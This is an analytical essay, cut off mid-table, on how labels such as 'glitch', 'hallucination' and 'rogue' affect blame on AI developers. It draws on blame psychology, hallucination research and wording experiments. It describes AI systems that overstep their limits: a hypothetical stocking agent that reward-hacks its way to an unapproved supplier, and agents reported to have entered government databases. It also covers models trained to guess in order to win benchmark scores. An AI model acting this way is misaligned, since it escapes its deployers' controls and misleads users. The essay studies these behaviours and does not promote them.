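# How calling AI misbehavior a "glitch," a "hallucination" or "rogue" affects the blame placed on developers

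## What the labels say, and why critics object to them

When an AI system does something harmful, the company behind it and the journalists who cover it usually call the event a "glitch," "malfunction" or "hallucination," or call the system "rogue." Critics of the AI industry argue that all of these words leave out the people who trained, tested and released the system, so those people get less blame than they should. This complaint treats three questions as one, though they can have different answers: whether a label is accurate, whether it changes what people think, and whether it changes who has to pay.

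Take an invented case. A pharmacy chain puts a chatbot on its website and instructs it not to answer questions about children's doses. A father asks one anyway. The chatbot replies with an adult dose of a painkiller, and his two-year-old spends the night in hospital. The AI company that built the underlying model knew from its own tests that the model ignored instructions of this kind about one time in fifty, and it released the model without adding a filter. A newspaper could report this in at least three ways:

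- "Glitch in pharmacy chatbot leads to wrong dose for toddler"
- "Rogue chatbot defies pharmacy's orders, gives toddler adult dose"
- "AI company released chatbot it knew could ignore safety instructions"

The facts partly support each headline. The AI company is the developer, the pharmacy is the deployer (the firm that offers the system or puts it to work), and the father is the user. A design decision is any choice a firm makes about training, testing, permissions, safeguards or release that makes a harm more or less likely. The AI company made one when it released the model without a filter, and the pharmacy made one when it relied only on a written instruction. Only the third headline mentions a design decision.

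### Who the doer is

Glitch framing is wording that presents a harm as a technical fault that nobody chose. "Bug" and "malfunction" are other examples, and "hallucination" often is too. In the first headline, a glitch leads to a wrong dose much as a storm leads to a power cut. The headline mentions nobody's actions, so readers who want to know who was responsible have to work it out themselves.

Rogue framing presents a harm as the system's own act, against its makers' wishes, as in "it went rogue," "it escaped" or "it disobeyed." The journalist Eoin Higgins (2026), in *There are no "rogue" AI agents*, argues that the word implies an independent decision to do something prohibited. Rogue framing therefore names the system as the one that acted, where the firm might have been named, while the other framing names no one.

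*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026), a review of why people see human qualities in AI, points out that a verb like "says" presents its subject as an agent, so "ChatGPT says" can suggest someone who means to speak. Wording that makes someone or something the doer of an act is called agentive. According to the review, such wording may strengthen the habit of humanizing machines without causing it. Psychologists call the underlying habit mind perception and usually divide it into perceptions of agency (planning and self-control) and experience (feelings). Calling a system "rogue" credits it with agency, because rebelling requires something like a plan.

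In AI research, "hallucination" means fluent output that is false or unsupported by its sources, and in that sense the word implies nothing about fault. In everyday English, though, a hallucination happens in a mind. As in rogue framing, the chatbot becomes the subject of the sentence, but what happens to it is involuntary. The word therefore suggests both that the chatbot has a mind and that it has an excuse, since a feverish patient isn't to blame for a false statement in the way a liar is.

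In May 2023, *AI isn't "hallucinating." We are*, published in the newsletter Untangled, objected instead that "hallucination" implies an aberration. Its example was that Bard, then Google's chatbot, told the technology journalist Casey Newton that Pete Buttigieg had become the first openly gay US president in 2020. Language models generate text by predicting likely next words, and "gay," "president," "2020" and "Pete Buttigieg" presumably often appear together online. On this view, the model was doing what its makers built it to do. This is a fair point about the mechanism, since the same process produces both true and false answers. But it doesn't show that Google wanted the false ones or could do nothing to make them rarer.

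The word "malfunction" appears in scientific writing as well as in public relations. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include both reliability problems, such as fabricated information, and loss of control, meaning AI systems that operate outside anyone's control. The same chapter therefore covers the kinds of behavior described as glitches and the kinds described as rogue. Unlike the chapter on malicious use, it deals with cases where nobody set out to do harm, though someone may still have been careless.

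Much the same holds for the definition of an "AI incident" in the OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024), a paper from an intergovernmental economic organization that wants a common system for reporting such events. The wording, which the research blog beSpacific reproduces, covers harms to which the "development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems" leads directly or indirectly. Malfunction is one route to a harm, and it stands beside development, the stage at which a firm makes most of its choices. In neither document does the word acquit anybody. (Product law gives "malfunction" a narrower job, which depends on whether a product departed from its own design.)

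Engineers can record that a system failed and separately rate whether its developer was careless, since both can be true of one event. Scott and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, classify each failure by the human intention behind it, as accidental, negligent, intentional or malicious. They call a failure negligent if nobody foresaw it but somebody could have. They rate preventability separately. They classify the failure of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which turned racist within hours of its release on Twitter, as accidental but preventable with some difficulty. They classify a fatal crash involving an Uber test car, whose software had dismissed a pedestrian as a false alarm, as negligent. They concede that such ratings are partly subjective and say the ratings have no legal meaning.

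### The critics' argument

The complaint is older than chatbots. In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum, a scholar of information science, described four barriers to accountability in a computerized society. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Moss et al., 2022), which she co-wrote, revisits them. One is "many hands," where so many people contribute to a system that no one person is obviously at fault. Another is ownership without liability, where firms claim property rights in software but disclaim responsibility for what it does. The other two closely resemble today's labels.

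Nissenbaum's barrier of "bugs" is the habit of treating software errors as natural hazards. If bugs are unavoidable in every large program, nobody has to answer for any particular one. Her "computer as scapegoat" is the habit of blaming the machine itself. Computers take over tasks that a responsible person used to do, so people blame the computer as they would have blamed that person. Once they have one explanation for an injury, they tend to underrate everyone else's part in it. She likened this to blaming a shooting on the bullet, which is a cause but has no intentions.

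Cooper and colleagues add that machine learning lets a firm switch between the two excuses. They imagine a skin-cancer detector with 94% accuracy. When a patient whose tumor it missed complains, the engineers reply that the model is performing as promised, since they expected some errors. If the patient won't accept this, the engineers can call the miss a bug. Yet the margin of error resulted from people's decisions about data, models and acceptable performance. The example also shows a weakness in Untangled's preferred correction, "It was doing what it was built to do," since a firm accused in those words can repeat them as a defense.

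What counts as an unavoidable bug changes over time, because new debugging tools can make a once excusable fault count as sloppy work. Cooper and colleagues give the example of discriminatory outputs. Many computer scientists built training methods to reduce the problem when they could have dismissed it as an inherent property of learning from data, and expectations of developers rose.

Blame can also fall on the nearest human operator, who had little control over what the system did, instead of on the firm or the machine. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Elish compares such operators, who absorb blame and so protect the technology, to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained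 away. The control room had no direct indicator of the critical water level, so the operators, who thought there was too much water, shut off the remaining pumps. Managers had known for weeks about clogging in the pipework and had kept the reactor running. Two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it mainly on human error. An Associated Press story on the regulator's findings also began with the operators and mentioned the poor design of control rooms only at the end.

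Elish's accident histories show where officials and reporters put the blame, but not how far readers agreed with them. Her idea adds "human error" to the list of labels worth watching, because it can protect a product just as "glitch" can. In 2023 a travel article on Microsoft's MSN site recommended the Ottawa Food Bank to tourists and suggested going "on an empty stomach." Microsoft blamed human error and said the text came from algorithmic techniques with human review, not a large language model. A commentary in Truthout, *Blaming Workers for AI Shortcomings*, calls that explanation disingenuous and suggests that AI was responsible, but admits that there is no way to know exactly what happened. The suspicion may be right, but this case is weak evidence for it.

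Present-day critics tend to run the whole argument in a few sentences. A 2021 editorial in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine took up a British outcry over an algorithm that affected students. People complained that the algorithm "got it wrong." In the editorial's view it had almost certainly done what people told it to do with the data it had, and because everyone blamed the machine, those who had specified it kept their positions. Spelled out, the reasoning has four steps:

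1. The firm made choices that caused the harm or made it more likely.
2. The label keeps those choices out of the reader's sight.
3. Readers therefore blame the firm less than they otherwise would.
4. Because people blame it less, the firm faces weaker sanctions.

These three claims need different kinds of evidence. The first is technical and historical, and checking it requires knowing how training and testing affect a model's behavior, and what a particular firm knew and did before a particular harm. Checking the second requires comparing the wording of statements and news reports with the record to see what they leave out. The third is psychological, and the cleanest test is an experiment in which otherwise identical stories differ only in the label. Surveys and angry comment threads can't isolate the label's effect, because readers who see the word "rogue" outside an experiment usually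 see a different story as well.

The fourth step involves law and politics. Blame is a judgment that someone is at fault, while liability is a legal duty to pay or to change conduct. They often occur together, but either can occur without the other. Under strict liability, as Cooper and colleagues note, a victim can get compensation without showing that anybody behaved badly. A company can also be harshly criticized in the press and never have to pay anything. Evidence for this step has to come from jurors, judges, regulators and statutes.

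The steps are also more independent than the critics suggest. Readers may assume that a company is behind every chatbot even when the headline leaves it out, in which case the second step holds and the third fails. A label may also be accurate and still shift blame. Higgins mixes the first three steps. He writes about OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) that got into Australian and US government databases while collecting data. He says "rogue" is the wrong word because nobody had restricted the agents from hacking, and that using it gives the company a way to escape responsibility. His evidence that no restriction existed is thin, because he relies heavily on a post in which the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, mentioned a review of the agents' internet access. Only the records of that year's incidents, which included a break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face,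 can settle what the agents had permission to do. Even if he is right about the permissions, his claim that the word helps the company escape responsibility is a prediction about how readers will react.

Some observers doubt that AI firms escape blame at all. Masley, in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, argues that a big company is far easier to blame than many scattered individuals. Strangers who reinforce one another's delusions on the internet stay anonymous and go unpunished, whereas OpenAI can face widespread condemnation each time a ChatGPT user loses touch with reality. The company is also easier to pressure, and its product easier to change. Masley agrees that nobody should use computers to dodge accountability, but he thinks it is very hard to do.

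### How a label could lower blame, or raise it

A rival hypothesis about "rogue" predicts the opposite of the critics' third step. Calling a product rogue implies that its maker lost control of it. A man whose dog gets loose and bites a child doesn't usually help himself by stressing how wild the dog is. Similarly, a firm that releases a system that can escape its control may look more reckless than one whose software had a bug.

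The way people arrive at blame helps explain how both hypotheses could be plausible. In *A Theory of Blame*, Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) propose a "path model," in which people ask themselves a series of questions and each answer determines the next question. The process starts when someone notices that an event has violated a norm, such as a child receiving an adult dose. They then ask whether an agent, meaning a person or a group, caused it. If not, they may feel angry or sad, but they have nobody to blame. If so, they ask whether the agent did it intentionally.

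What people consider next depends on whether they think the act was intentional. If it was, they look at the agent's reasons, and blame is light if the reasons justify the act and heavy if they don't. If it was unintentional, they ask whether the agent should have prevented the harm (obligation) and could have done so (capacity). Capacity includes being able to foresee the event and being physically able to stop it. People follow this order by default but skip ahead when they already know an answer.

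The word "glitch" can interrupt this path early. A reader who takes the wrong dose for a mere technical event may stop looking for an agent before reaching any company. Computing makes this easy because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* observes, it can obscure the causal links between what a person did and what eventually happened. Even if the reader does think of the company, "glitch" implies that nobody intended the error and hints that nobody could have prevented it. The first is usually true. The second needs checking, and a firm can deserve blame without any intent. Untangled makes this point with a distinction that Nissenbaum took from the philosopher Joel Feinberg: a person who foresees a likely harm and does nothing to prevent it is reckless, and one who carelessly fails to consider it is negligent.

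"Hallucination" mostly affects how readers judge intention and capacity. It identifies the chatbot as the source of the error but suggests that the chatbot couldn't help it. Readers who think hallucinating is just what language models do may conclude that the developer couldn't help it either. Others could conclude the opposite, because if everyone knows that these models make things up, then the developer knew it too, and so did the pharmacy that offered one to worried parents.

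Calling an AI "rogue" presents it as an agent that could itself have caused the harm. It is uncertain whether people see it that way. In the path model, an agent is eligible for blame only if it can understand norms and adjust its behavior to them, which is why infants aren't blamed. Even if people do see the AI as an agent, that doesn't necessarily clear the developer. Malle and colleagues hold that even a modest causal contribution is enough for people to go on to ask about intention, and building the chatbot is surely a contribution. Since the firm plainly didn't want the system to disobey, people then ask whether it had an obligation to prevent the harm and whether it could have done so. The critics and the rival hypothesis diverge on this step. Readers may think that nobody could have stopped a machine with a will of its own, or that a firm which makes such machines has a special duty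 to control them. The theory allows both readings but gives some support to the second, because knowing about a risk can create an obligation to take extra care, and people blame those higher up a hierarchy more for failing to prevent harm.

Malle and colleagues were writing about how people judge other people, and they found little direct evidence on obligation because most experiments hold it constant. In *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, Spellman also questions the sequence, replying that people may go back and forth between whom they blame and what they think caused the harm, while imagining how things could have gone otherwise. If so, a reader who already distrusts AI companies might hear "glitch" as an excuse and blame the firm more for offering it.

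The third headline, about the company's decision, affects the same path by naming the firm as the cause and reporting what it knew. A reader who then learns about the missing filter can also imagine the company having used one. In one experiment that Malle and colleagues cite, people blamed a driver more for a freak accident once a simple precaution, putting on seat belts, came to mind. How much blame the AI company deserves for the wrong dose depends on whether such a filter would have worked.

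## Technical evidence: how far developers' choices cause the behavior

The critics' first step looks easy in the invented pharmacy case because the AI company knew its model's failure rate and skipped an available filter. Real cases are harder because nobody at an AI company writes code that tells a chatbot to make up a birthday, and engineers often can't say why a chatbot gave a particular wrong answer. Judging how much the company's choices contributed requires knowing how training produces wrong answers.

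### How a language model comes to state falsehoods

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, software adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts a huge body of text well. The resulting base model can continue any text plausibly. In post-training, developers reward some kinds of answer over others, which turns the base model into an assistant.

The most discussed account of how these stages produce false statements is *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), written mainly by OpenAI researchers. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

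Spelling and grammar follow patterns that a model can learn from examples, but a person's name doesn't predict their birthday. A base model that has learned what birthday sentences look like will still finish one with a date, whether or not the right date was in its training text.

Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing writing with sorting. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them valid and half random errors, which the model's own probabilities must sort into the two groups. They prove that a base model's error rate when it writes is tied to its error rate when it sorts:

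error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid statements, E is the number of erroneous ones, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in its training text. For birthdays both corrections are small, because there are 364 wrong dates for every right one and pretraining pushes δ toward zero. If a person's birthday never appeared in the training text, sorting is no better than chance, so the sorting error is about one half and the lower limit on errors in writing approaches 100%.

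To estimate how common such gaps are, the same authors borrow a method from Alan Turing that uses the share of items seen exactly once in a sample to estimate how much remains unseen. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It should rarely miss a country's capital, which appears many times. The proof assumes training text without errors, but real text contains them. *Innovation* (2026) points out an odder limitation in an earlier version of the theory, which counted only what the source documents contained as fact. A true statement missing from Wikipedia would therefore be a hallucination for a model trained on Wikipedia.

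Errors also have causes other than rare facts. Models are notorious for inventing references, even though books and articles get mentioned many times. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the successor paper in *Nature*, suggests that neural networks store titles less reliably than a database would. Asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK," DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, partly because language models process chunks of words rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, which the same company trained to reason step by step, counted correctly. Models also repeat popular misconceptions from their training text, so, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes, a wrong answer need not be a random guess.

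### Tests that reward guessing

A developer could use post-training to teach the model to say "I don't know," but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know." A model with a 20% chance of being right about a birthday would earn 0.2 points on average by guessing and 0 by saying "I don't know," and guessing would still score higher on average if the chance were only 1%.

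If an error instead loses 3 points, the guess is worth 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 points, so it is better not to answer. At confidence p the expected score is p − 3(1 − p), which is above zero only when p is more than 75%. In general, a deduction of L points makes answering worthwhile only above a confidence of L/(1 + L). (The 2025 paper misprints the deduction for 75% as 2 points, though its own formula gives 3.) *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) applies a deduction of 4 points, and so a threshold of 80%, to commercial products that look up documents before answering. The vendors aren't told about the deduction, because the aim is to measure how readily the products decline to answer as sold.

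Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know." The tenth, WildBench, could rate an answer of "I don't know" below a fair answer containing hallucinations. Developers advertise their scores on tests like these and use scores to choose between versions of a model.

Two OpenAI models with about the same factual knowledge differed greatly in how often they guessed. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini answered almost everything and got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63.2% of the questions and got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. o4-mini did better on accuracy, the usual measure, but subtracting 3 points for each error would give it about −210 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini about −46. When Kalai and colleagues told both models to guess if unsure, their accuracy was nearly the same,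 at 20.2% and 21.8%. Both models are old now, so the results are of little use for judging current products, but they are strong evidence that a developer can change how often its model answers wrongly without increasing the model's factual knowledge.

The *Nature* paper also tried a simple remedy on four models in February 2026: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. Wrong answers fell by about two-thirds for three of the models and by about a third for Claude Opus 4.5. Right answers also fell, by 3 to 13 percentage points, so a company that adopted the remedy would have looked worse on a standard accuracy table. It would also have paid for extra computing. Stating the penalty for errors in the question made the models abstain more, but not enough. With 3 points off for an error, all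 four scored below zero without the remedy, so they would have done better by never answering.

This supports the critics, but outside groups write many of the tests, so the incentive to guess comes from many groups. Blaming leaderboards may also be convenient for researchers at a leading developer. Still, the developer decides which scores to pursue and which version to sell. The experiment shows that ordinary scoring makes a more cautious model look worse, but not that any firm turned one down for that reason.

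### Whether the errors are avoidable

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the whole explanation. They argue that a transformer (the kind of neural network behind most language models) has no mechanism for detecting when it lacks the facts. It must produce a next word, so in their view calling a false answer a "guess" wrongly implies that the model could have abstained. They argue that changing the rewards may alter the style of the model's answers but can't remove the cause of the false ones.

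Later evidence goes against part of this. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ten small open models on questions that were sometimes impossible to answer, for instance because a document was missing. Just before each model produced its first word, they compared its highest score for starting an answer with its highest score for starting a phrase like "I don't know." This comparison correctly ranked pairs of answerable and unanswerable questions about 81% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. The models therefore contained information about which questions they couldn't answer, yet on 27% of the unanswerable questions the score for answering was still higher. Parts of the earlier layers raised that score, and parts of the later layers didn't lower it enough. Nguyen and colleagues call this a failure of control, not of knowledge. A small add-on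 that read the relevant parts of the network improved the decision whether to answer by 12.2 percentage points.

Changing the reward also works, at least to a degree. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate training reward for "I don't know" significantly cut wrong answers without badly hurting performance, particularly in larger models. Ackermann and Emanuilov could reply that the underlying mechanism is unchanged, but their own remedy is an external checker that blocks answers it can't verify, and a firm can choose whether to install one. Whether the flaw lies in the rewards or in the architecture therefore matters less for blame than it might seem, because someone chose to sell that architecture without a checker.

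Some errors will remain under any scoring rule that leaves a model useful. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* states that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer, but that hallucinations aren't inevitable, because a model can abstain. A model could avoid hallucinating by answering a fixed list of questions and declining the rest, but few people would pay for it. A model that answers whenever it is more than 75% confident will still be wrong sometimes, even if its confidence is perfectly calibrated.

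Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, goes further and argues that human control over specific falsehoods is minimal. Her opening example is Google's AI Overview, which in February 2025 presented as fact an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees powering computers. Google surely didn't choose that particular error, but it had a hand in every layer where Shao says such an error could have been stopped, from the selection of data to the checks on outputs. Its position resembles that of a town that raises its speed limit and can expect more crashes, but doesn't choose who crashes. The term "design decision" therefore fits a developer's error rate, and what happens after an error, much better than it fits any single false sentence.

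### Agents that exceed their task

Suppose the pharmacy also uses an AI agent to restock its shelves and instructs it to buy only from approved suppliers. The agent then orders a thousand boxes of painkillers from an unapproved wholesaler. "Rogue agent defies pharmacy" would be a natural headline.

Training might be part of the explanation. If the developer rewarded completed orders and never checked who the supplier was, training would have strengthened whatever got orders completed, including ignoring the list. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for a system earning its reward in a way its designers didn't want. The pharmacy made choices too. It gave the agent an account that could pay any seller. A manager used to approve large orders, but somebody switched that step off because it delayed deliveries. The agent's log recorded the strange supplier at two in the morning, but nobody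 read it until the invoice came.

Training affects how often an agent attempts something it shouldn't, while permissions, approvals and monitoring determine what an attempt leads to. As with false answers, the firms' choices explain the frequency and the damage better than they explain why a particular incident happened when it did. The case for calling the harm a design decision is stronger for agents than for false answers, because a payment account can refuse every unapproved seller however the model behaves, while no filter can recognize every false sentence. Product law has a similar concept, the "reasonable alternative design." Deployers are responsible for many of these controls, so a critic who names only the developer may also be leaving someone out.

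Freire and colleagues suggest the term "agentic tool" for a system that acts with some autonomy while its objectives and constraints "remain grounded in human design and use." The term fits the stocking agent well as long as "grounded in" doesn't mean "intended," because nobody at either firm wanted the painkillers.

### Is safety a property of the model?

The division of responsibility between developer and deployer depends partly on where the danger lies. In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI Snake Oil in 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. Their main example is a phishing email. Its text can be ordinary, because the malicious part is the web page it links to, which the model never sees. A model that refused to write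 any such email would have to refuse marketing emails too. The best defenses are therefore outside the model, in tools such as email scanners.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't mean this as an excuse for developers. They think the opposite belief persists because it is convenient for companies, which could certify a model as safe and be liable only if that guarantee failed. They also say developers should, morally, bear some of the cost of harmful uses. But their essay is mostly about misuse, and they say the argument applies "less strongly" to accidents and reward hacking. They also say it makes sense to study the model itself when people rely on flawed medical advice. The toddler's wrong dose is closer to those cases than to phishing.

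In a reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, Cullen (2024) objected to the blanket claim that safety is not a model property, because some safety measures work best in the model and others in the surrounding system. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) describe the same split as one between professions. Traditional safety engineers assess a system in its context of use, such as a self-driving car on a certain kind of road. People who work on the safety of the most advanced models usually assess traits that matter in any context, such as a model's ability to evade human control.

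Many alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, hold that unintended goals are among those traits. If the cheapest supplier was also an approved one in all of the stocking agent's training exercises, "buy from approved suppliers" and "buy from the cheapest" would fit the training equally well, and the agent may have learned the second. The difference would show only when an unapproved seller was the cheapest. On this view, the problem lies in the trained model and persists across settings, so it would cause trouble for other customers too. Shao cites a related finding by Betley and colleagues (2025) that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can leave it broadly misaligned, meaning that it departs from what its makers want in other areas as well.

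The two sides could settle many cases by testing the same model in a different setting. If restricting the account stops the bad purchases but the agent keeps attempting them, both sides are partly right, because the restriction prevents the harm but the tendency remains. If the agent attempts them in only one pharmacy's setup, that setup deserves more of the attention.

If an AI system were pursuing a goal its developers didn't intend, "rogue" would be a more accurate word than its critics allow. But the goal would still have come from the way the developers trained the system, even if they couldn't have found it by reading the code. What they deserve blame for would depend on what their tests showed, or would have shown if they had run them.

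### Other words for "hallucination"

Critics of the term "hallucination" have proposed several substitutes, each implying a different cause, and Freire and colleagues review the main ones. Mills and Angell prefer "mirage" because it is the user who experiences the deceptive appearance of reliability. They also worry that "hallucination" distracts from the need for better model design. But a mirage is a natural phenomenon, so using the word for a commercial product's errors obscures the manufacturer's role even more than "hallucination" does.

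"Confabulation," which Smith and colleagues favor, comes from medicine, where patients with memory loss fill the gaps with false memories without meaning to deceive anyone. The term fits the three invented birthdays well. Some researchers use it only for arbitrary wrong answers, and in that sense it fits less well when a model confidently repeats a popular myth. Like "hallucination," it implies that the chatbot isn't to blame, and it doesn't suggest that someone rewarded the chatbot for filling the gaps.

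Hicks, Humphries and Slater call the output "bullshit," meaning speech produced without concern for whether it is true. The word is accusatory, and it is a fairly accurate description of what results from training that rewards an answer for sounding right. But it sounds like a judgment of the chatbot's character, while blame depends on whether the company was indifferent to the truth, which has to be shown from what the company did. "Fabrication" has a similar problem, because in everyday English it usually suggests that someone knowingly made something up.

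Kalai and colleagues explain the problem as "guessing." The word is useful because it leads readers to ask why the model didn't abstain, and the answer involves the scoring and the people who chose it. But "guessing" is the wrong word when a model copies a misconception or miscounts letters. "False answer" covers all of these cases and implies no cause, so a reporter who uses it still has to find out what the developer did.

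## Experiments that change only the wording

A researcher could test whether "glitch" or "rogue" protects a company from blame by writing up the pharmacy case twice, changing only that word, and asking two groups of readers how much they blame the AI developer. Nobody seems to have published this experiment. A search of preprints found none that varies "hallucination," "glitch" or "malfunction" and measures blame on the firm, but it didn't cover "rogue" or psychology journals, so one may exist. For now, the evidence for the critics' third step comes from experiments on related topics, mostly the grammar of accident reports and humanlike descriptions of AI.

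Nearly all of these are vignette experiments, in which researchers randomly assign each person one version of a short story to judge. A reliable difference in judgments must therefore come from the text, but what researchers can conclude about labels depends on which words changed.

### "She toppled the candle"

The best-known experiments of this kind do not involve computers. Fausey and Boroditsky (2010), in *How much for a transitive?*, gave 236 Stanford students an account of a restaurant fire. A diner called Mrs. Smith stands up, her napkin lands on a candle, and soon the tablecloth and carpet are burning. The two versions of the account use the same nouns, verbs and adjectives, but the agentive one reads "she toppled the candle" and the other reads "the candle toppled."

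On a scale from 1 to 7, readers of the agentive version rated Mrs. Smith's blame at 4.83 on average, compared with 4.01 among readers of the other version. They also wanted her to pay more of the $1,500 in damage, $935 compared with $689. Both gaps are about half a standard deviation, which psychologists usually call a medium effect. The difference in averages is easy to see, but many people in the two groups still gave the same answer.

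A second experiment, with 179 students, tested whether wording affects the payment only by changing how much readers blame Mrs. Smith. This time readers also learned that an independent panel had scored her blame at 1, 4 or 7 on a scale from 0 to 8. The payment rose with the panel's score, from $426 at a score of 1 to $974 at a score of 7, but the agentive wording still added $153 on average. Some readers may have privately disagreed with the panel, but the result suggests that wording can change a penalty even after someone else has decided how much a person is to blame. The critics' argument treats penalties as depending on blame, so it leaves out this possibility.

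Fausey and Boroditsky based their third experiment on an event that most Americans had heard of. At the 2004 Super Bowl, Justin Timberlake pulled away part of Janet Jackson's costume and exposed her breast on national television. Of 589 people recruited online, some read that he "tore part of the bodice" and others that "part of the bodice tore." One group only read about the event, another watched the video before reading, and a third watched it afterward.

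Participants then divided 100% of the blame among Timberlake, Jackson and chance, so any increase in one share had to reduce another. Timberlake's share was 38.8% after the agentive text and 30.5% after the other one. Chance's share rose from 33.9% to 42.9%, and Jackson's hardly changed. The fine that people wanted for Timberlake was about $88,800 after the agentive text and $58,000 after the other, although more than half of all the answers were zero, probably because the question mentioned that a court had thrown out the real fine. Watching the video did not detectably change the effect of the wording.

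Timberlake's apology introduced the phrase "wardrobe malfunction," a clear example of glitch framing, but neither text in the experiment included it. The experiment tested the effect of changing the verbs. Still, the change shifted blame from a person to chance, as critics expect "glitch" to do for a company, even though the event was famous and many participants had just watched it.

Timberlake's situation is very different from an AI developer's, though. He was on stage with his hand on the costume, whereas a developer made its decisions months before the harm and miles away from it, so readers have to infer its involvement whichever verb the reporter picks. The nearest equivalent would compare "AI company released chatbot that gave wrong dose" with "chatbot glitch led to wrong dose," which changes the facts as well as the grammar.

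### How well the effect holds up

Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić (2022), in *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame*, repeated the two candle experiments with the original materials. They found the original effects again in both experiments with a large sample of native English speakers in the United States. With Croatian students reading in Croatian, the agentive wording had a smaller effect on blame in the first experiment and no effect on the payment in either experiment.

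Posavec, in *The role of linguistic agentivity in the attribution of blame*, extended the Croatian work to other accident stories. The wording changed blame in only some of them and the penalty in none. For English, Sudo, Durant and colleagues (2019) report in a conference poster, *'he Ignited the Napkin' Versus 'the Napkin Ignited'*, that the cues affected both blame and financial liability among undergraduates. The original finding is therefore fairly solid for English speakers judging the tablecloth fire, but much less so for other languages or accidents.

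This might be partly because languages differ in how they normally describe accidents. Fausey and Boroditsky mention a court case in Northern California in which a Spanish-speaking defendant said "se me cayó," roughly "it happened to me that she fell." The court heard it in English as "I dropped her." Both phrasings are ordinary in their own language, but the English one sounds much more like a confession.

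Readers who let the wording affect how much blame they assign may be drawing a sensible conclusion. "The candle toppled" is more compatible with a wobbly table being the cause than "she toppled the candle" is. An agentive sentence is also some evidence of what the speaker believes about the event. In *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?*, people described an event they had just watched. Those who thought the outcome was intentional were more likely to use agentive verbs, and people who used such verbs tended to assign more financial responsibility.

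A reader who blames a company less after seeing the word "glitch" may be assuming that the reporter looked into the failure and found that nobody had made a bad decision. Blaming the company less is reasonable if the reporter did so, but a mistake if the reporter just copied the word from the company's press release. An experiment can measure the shift in blame but can't show whether it is justified, because that depends on what the company did.

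Real-world correlations between wording and blame are hard to use because the wording may itself depend on what happened. In the records of London's central criminal court from 1674 to 1913, Fausey and Boroditsky found guilty verdicts in 77% of cases containing the words "burned it" and 57% of those containing "it burned." For "killed" and "died" the figures were 65% and 56%. But witnesses presumably said "burned it" more often when they had seen somebody burn something. In *Assessing Cognitive Linguistic Influences in the Assignment of Blame*, Zhou, Smith and Lee studied more than 22,000 accounts from a forum where strangers judge whether the writer was in the wrong, and found that grammar differed with the verdict there too.

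There is less evidence on blame for institutions than on blame for individuals, such as a diner who causes an accident. In a conference poster, *Language and Decision Making*, Cheek (2019) studied how metaphor and grammar affect judgments of police officers who have harmed civilians. The abstract reports only one influence, the participants' political party, which affected their ratings of blame and of how severe the punishment should be. Many people already have opinions about the police, and the choice of verb may not change those opinions much. The same could be true of people with firm opinions about AI companies.

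### "Dr. A.I."

The experiment closest to the critics' claim is Petersen and Almor's (2025), reported in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*. They recruited 157 students from psychology and linguistics classes at the University of South Carolina and analyzed the answers of 122, excluding 35 who did not finish or failed to recall the main points of the story.

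The story concerns "Dr. A.I.," a language model from the company Health A.I. It recommends a dangerous home cure for the common cold, several people end up in hospital, and one dies. The families are preparing a large lawsuit against the company. In the agentive version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure. In the version that treats the AI as an instrument, the recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I." Participants rated how responsible the AI, the company and the patients were on separate scales from 1 to 100, so all three ratings could rise or fall together.

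Petersen and Almor predicted that the agentive version would raise the AI's responsibility and lower the company's. They report that it did lower the company's, with a p-value of 0.036, and conclude that participants at every level of experience with AI held the company less responsible. The average ratings look quite different:

| Who the students rated | AI as agent (57 students) | AI as instrument (65 students) |
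|---|---|---|
| The company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| The AI | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| The patients | 42.8 | 42.1 |

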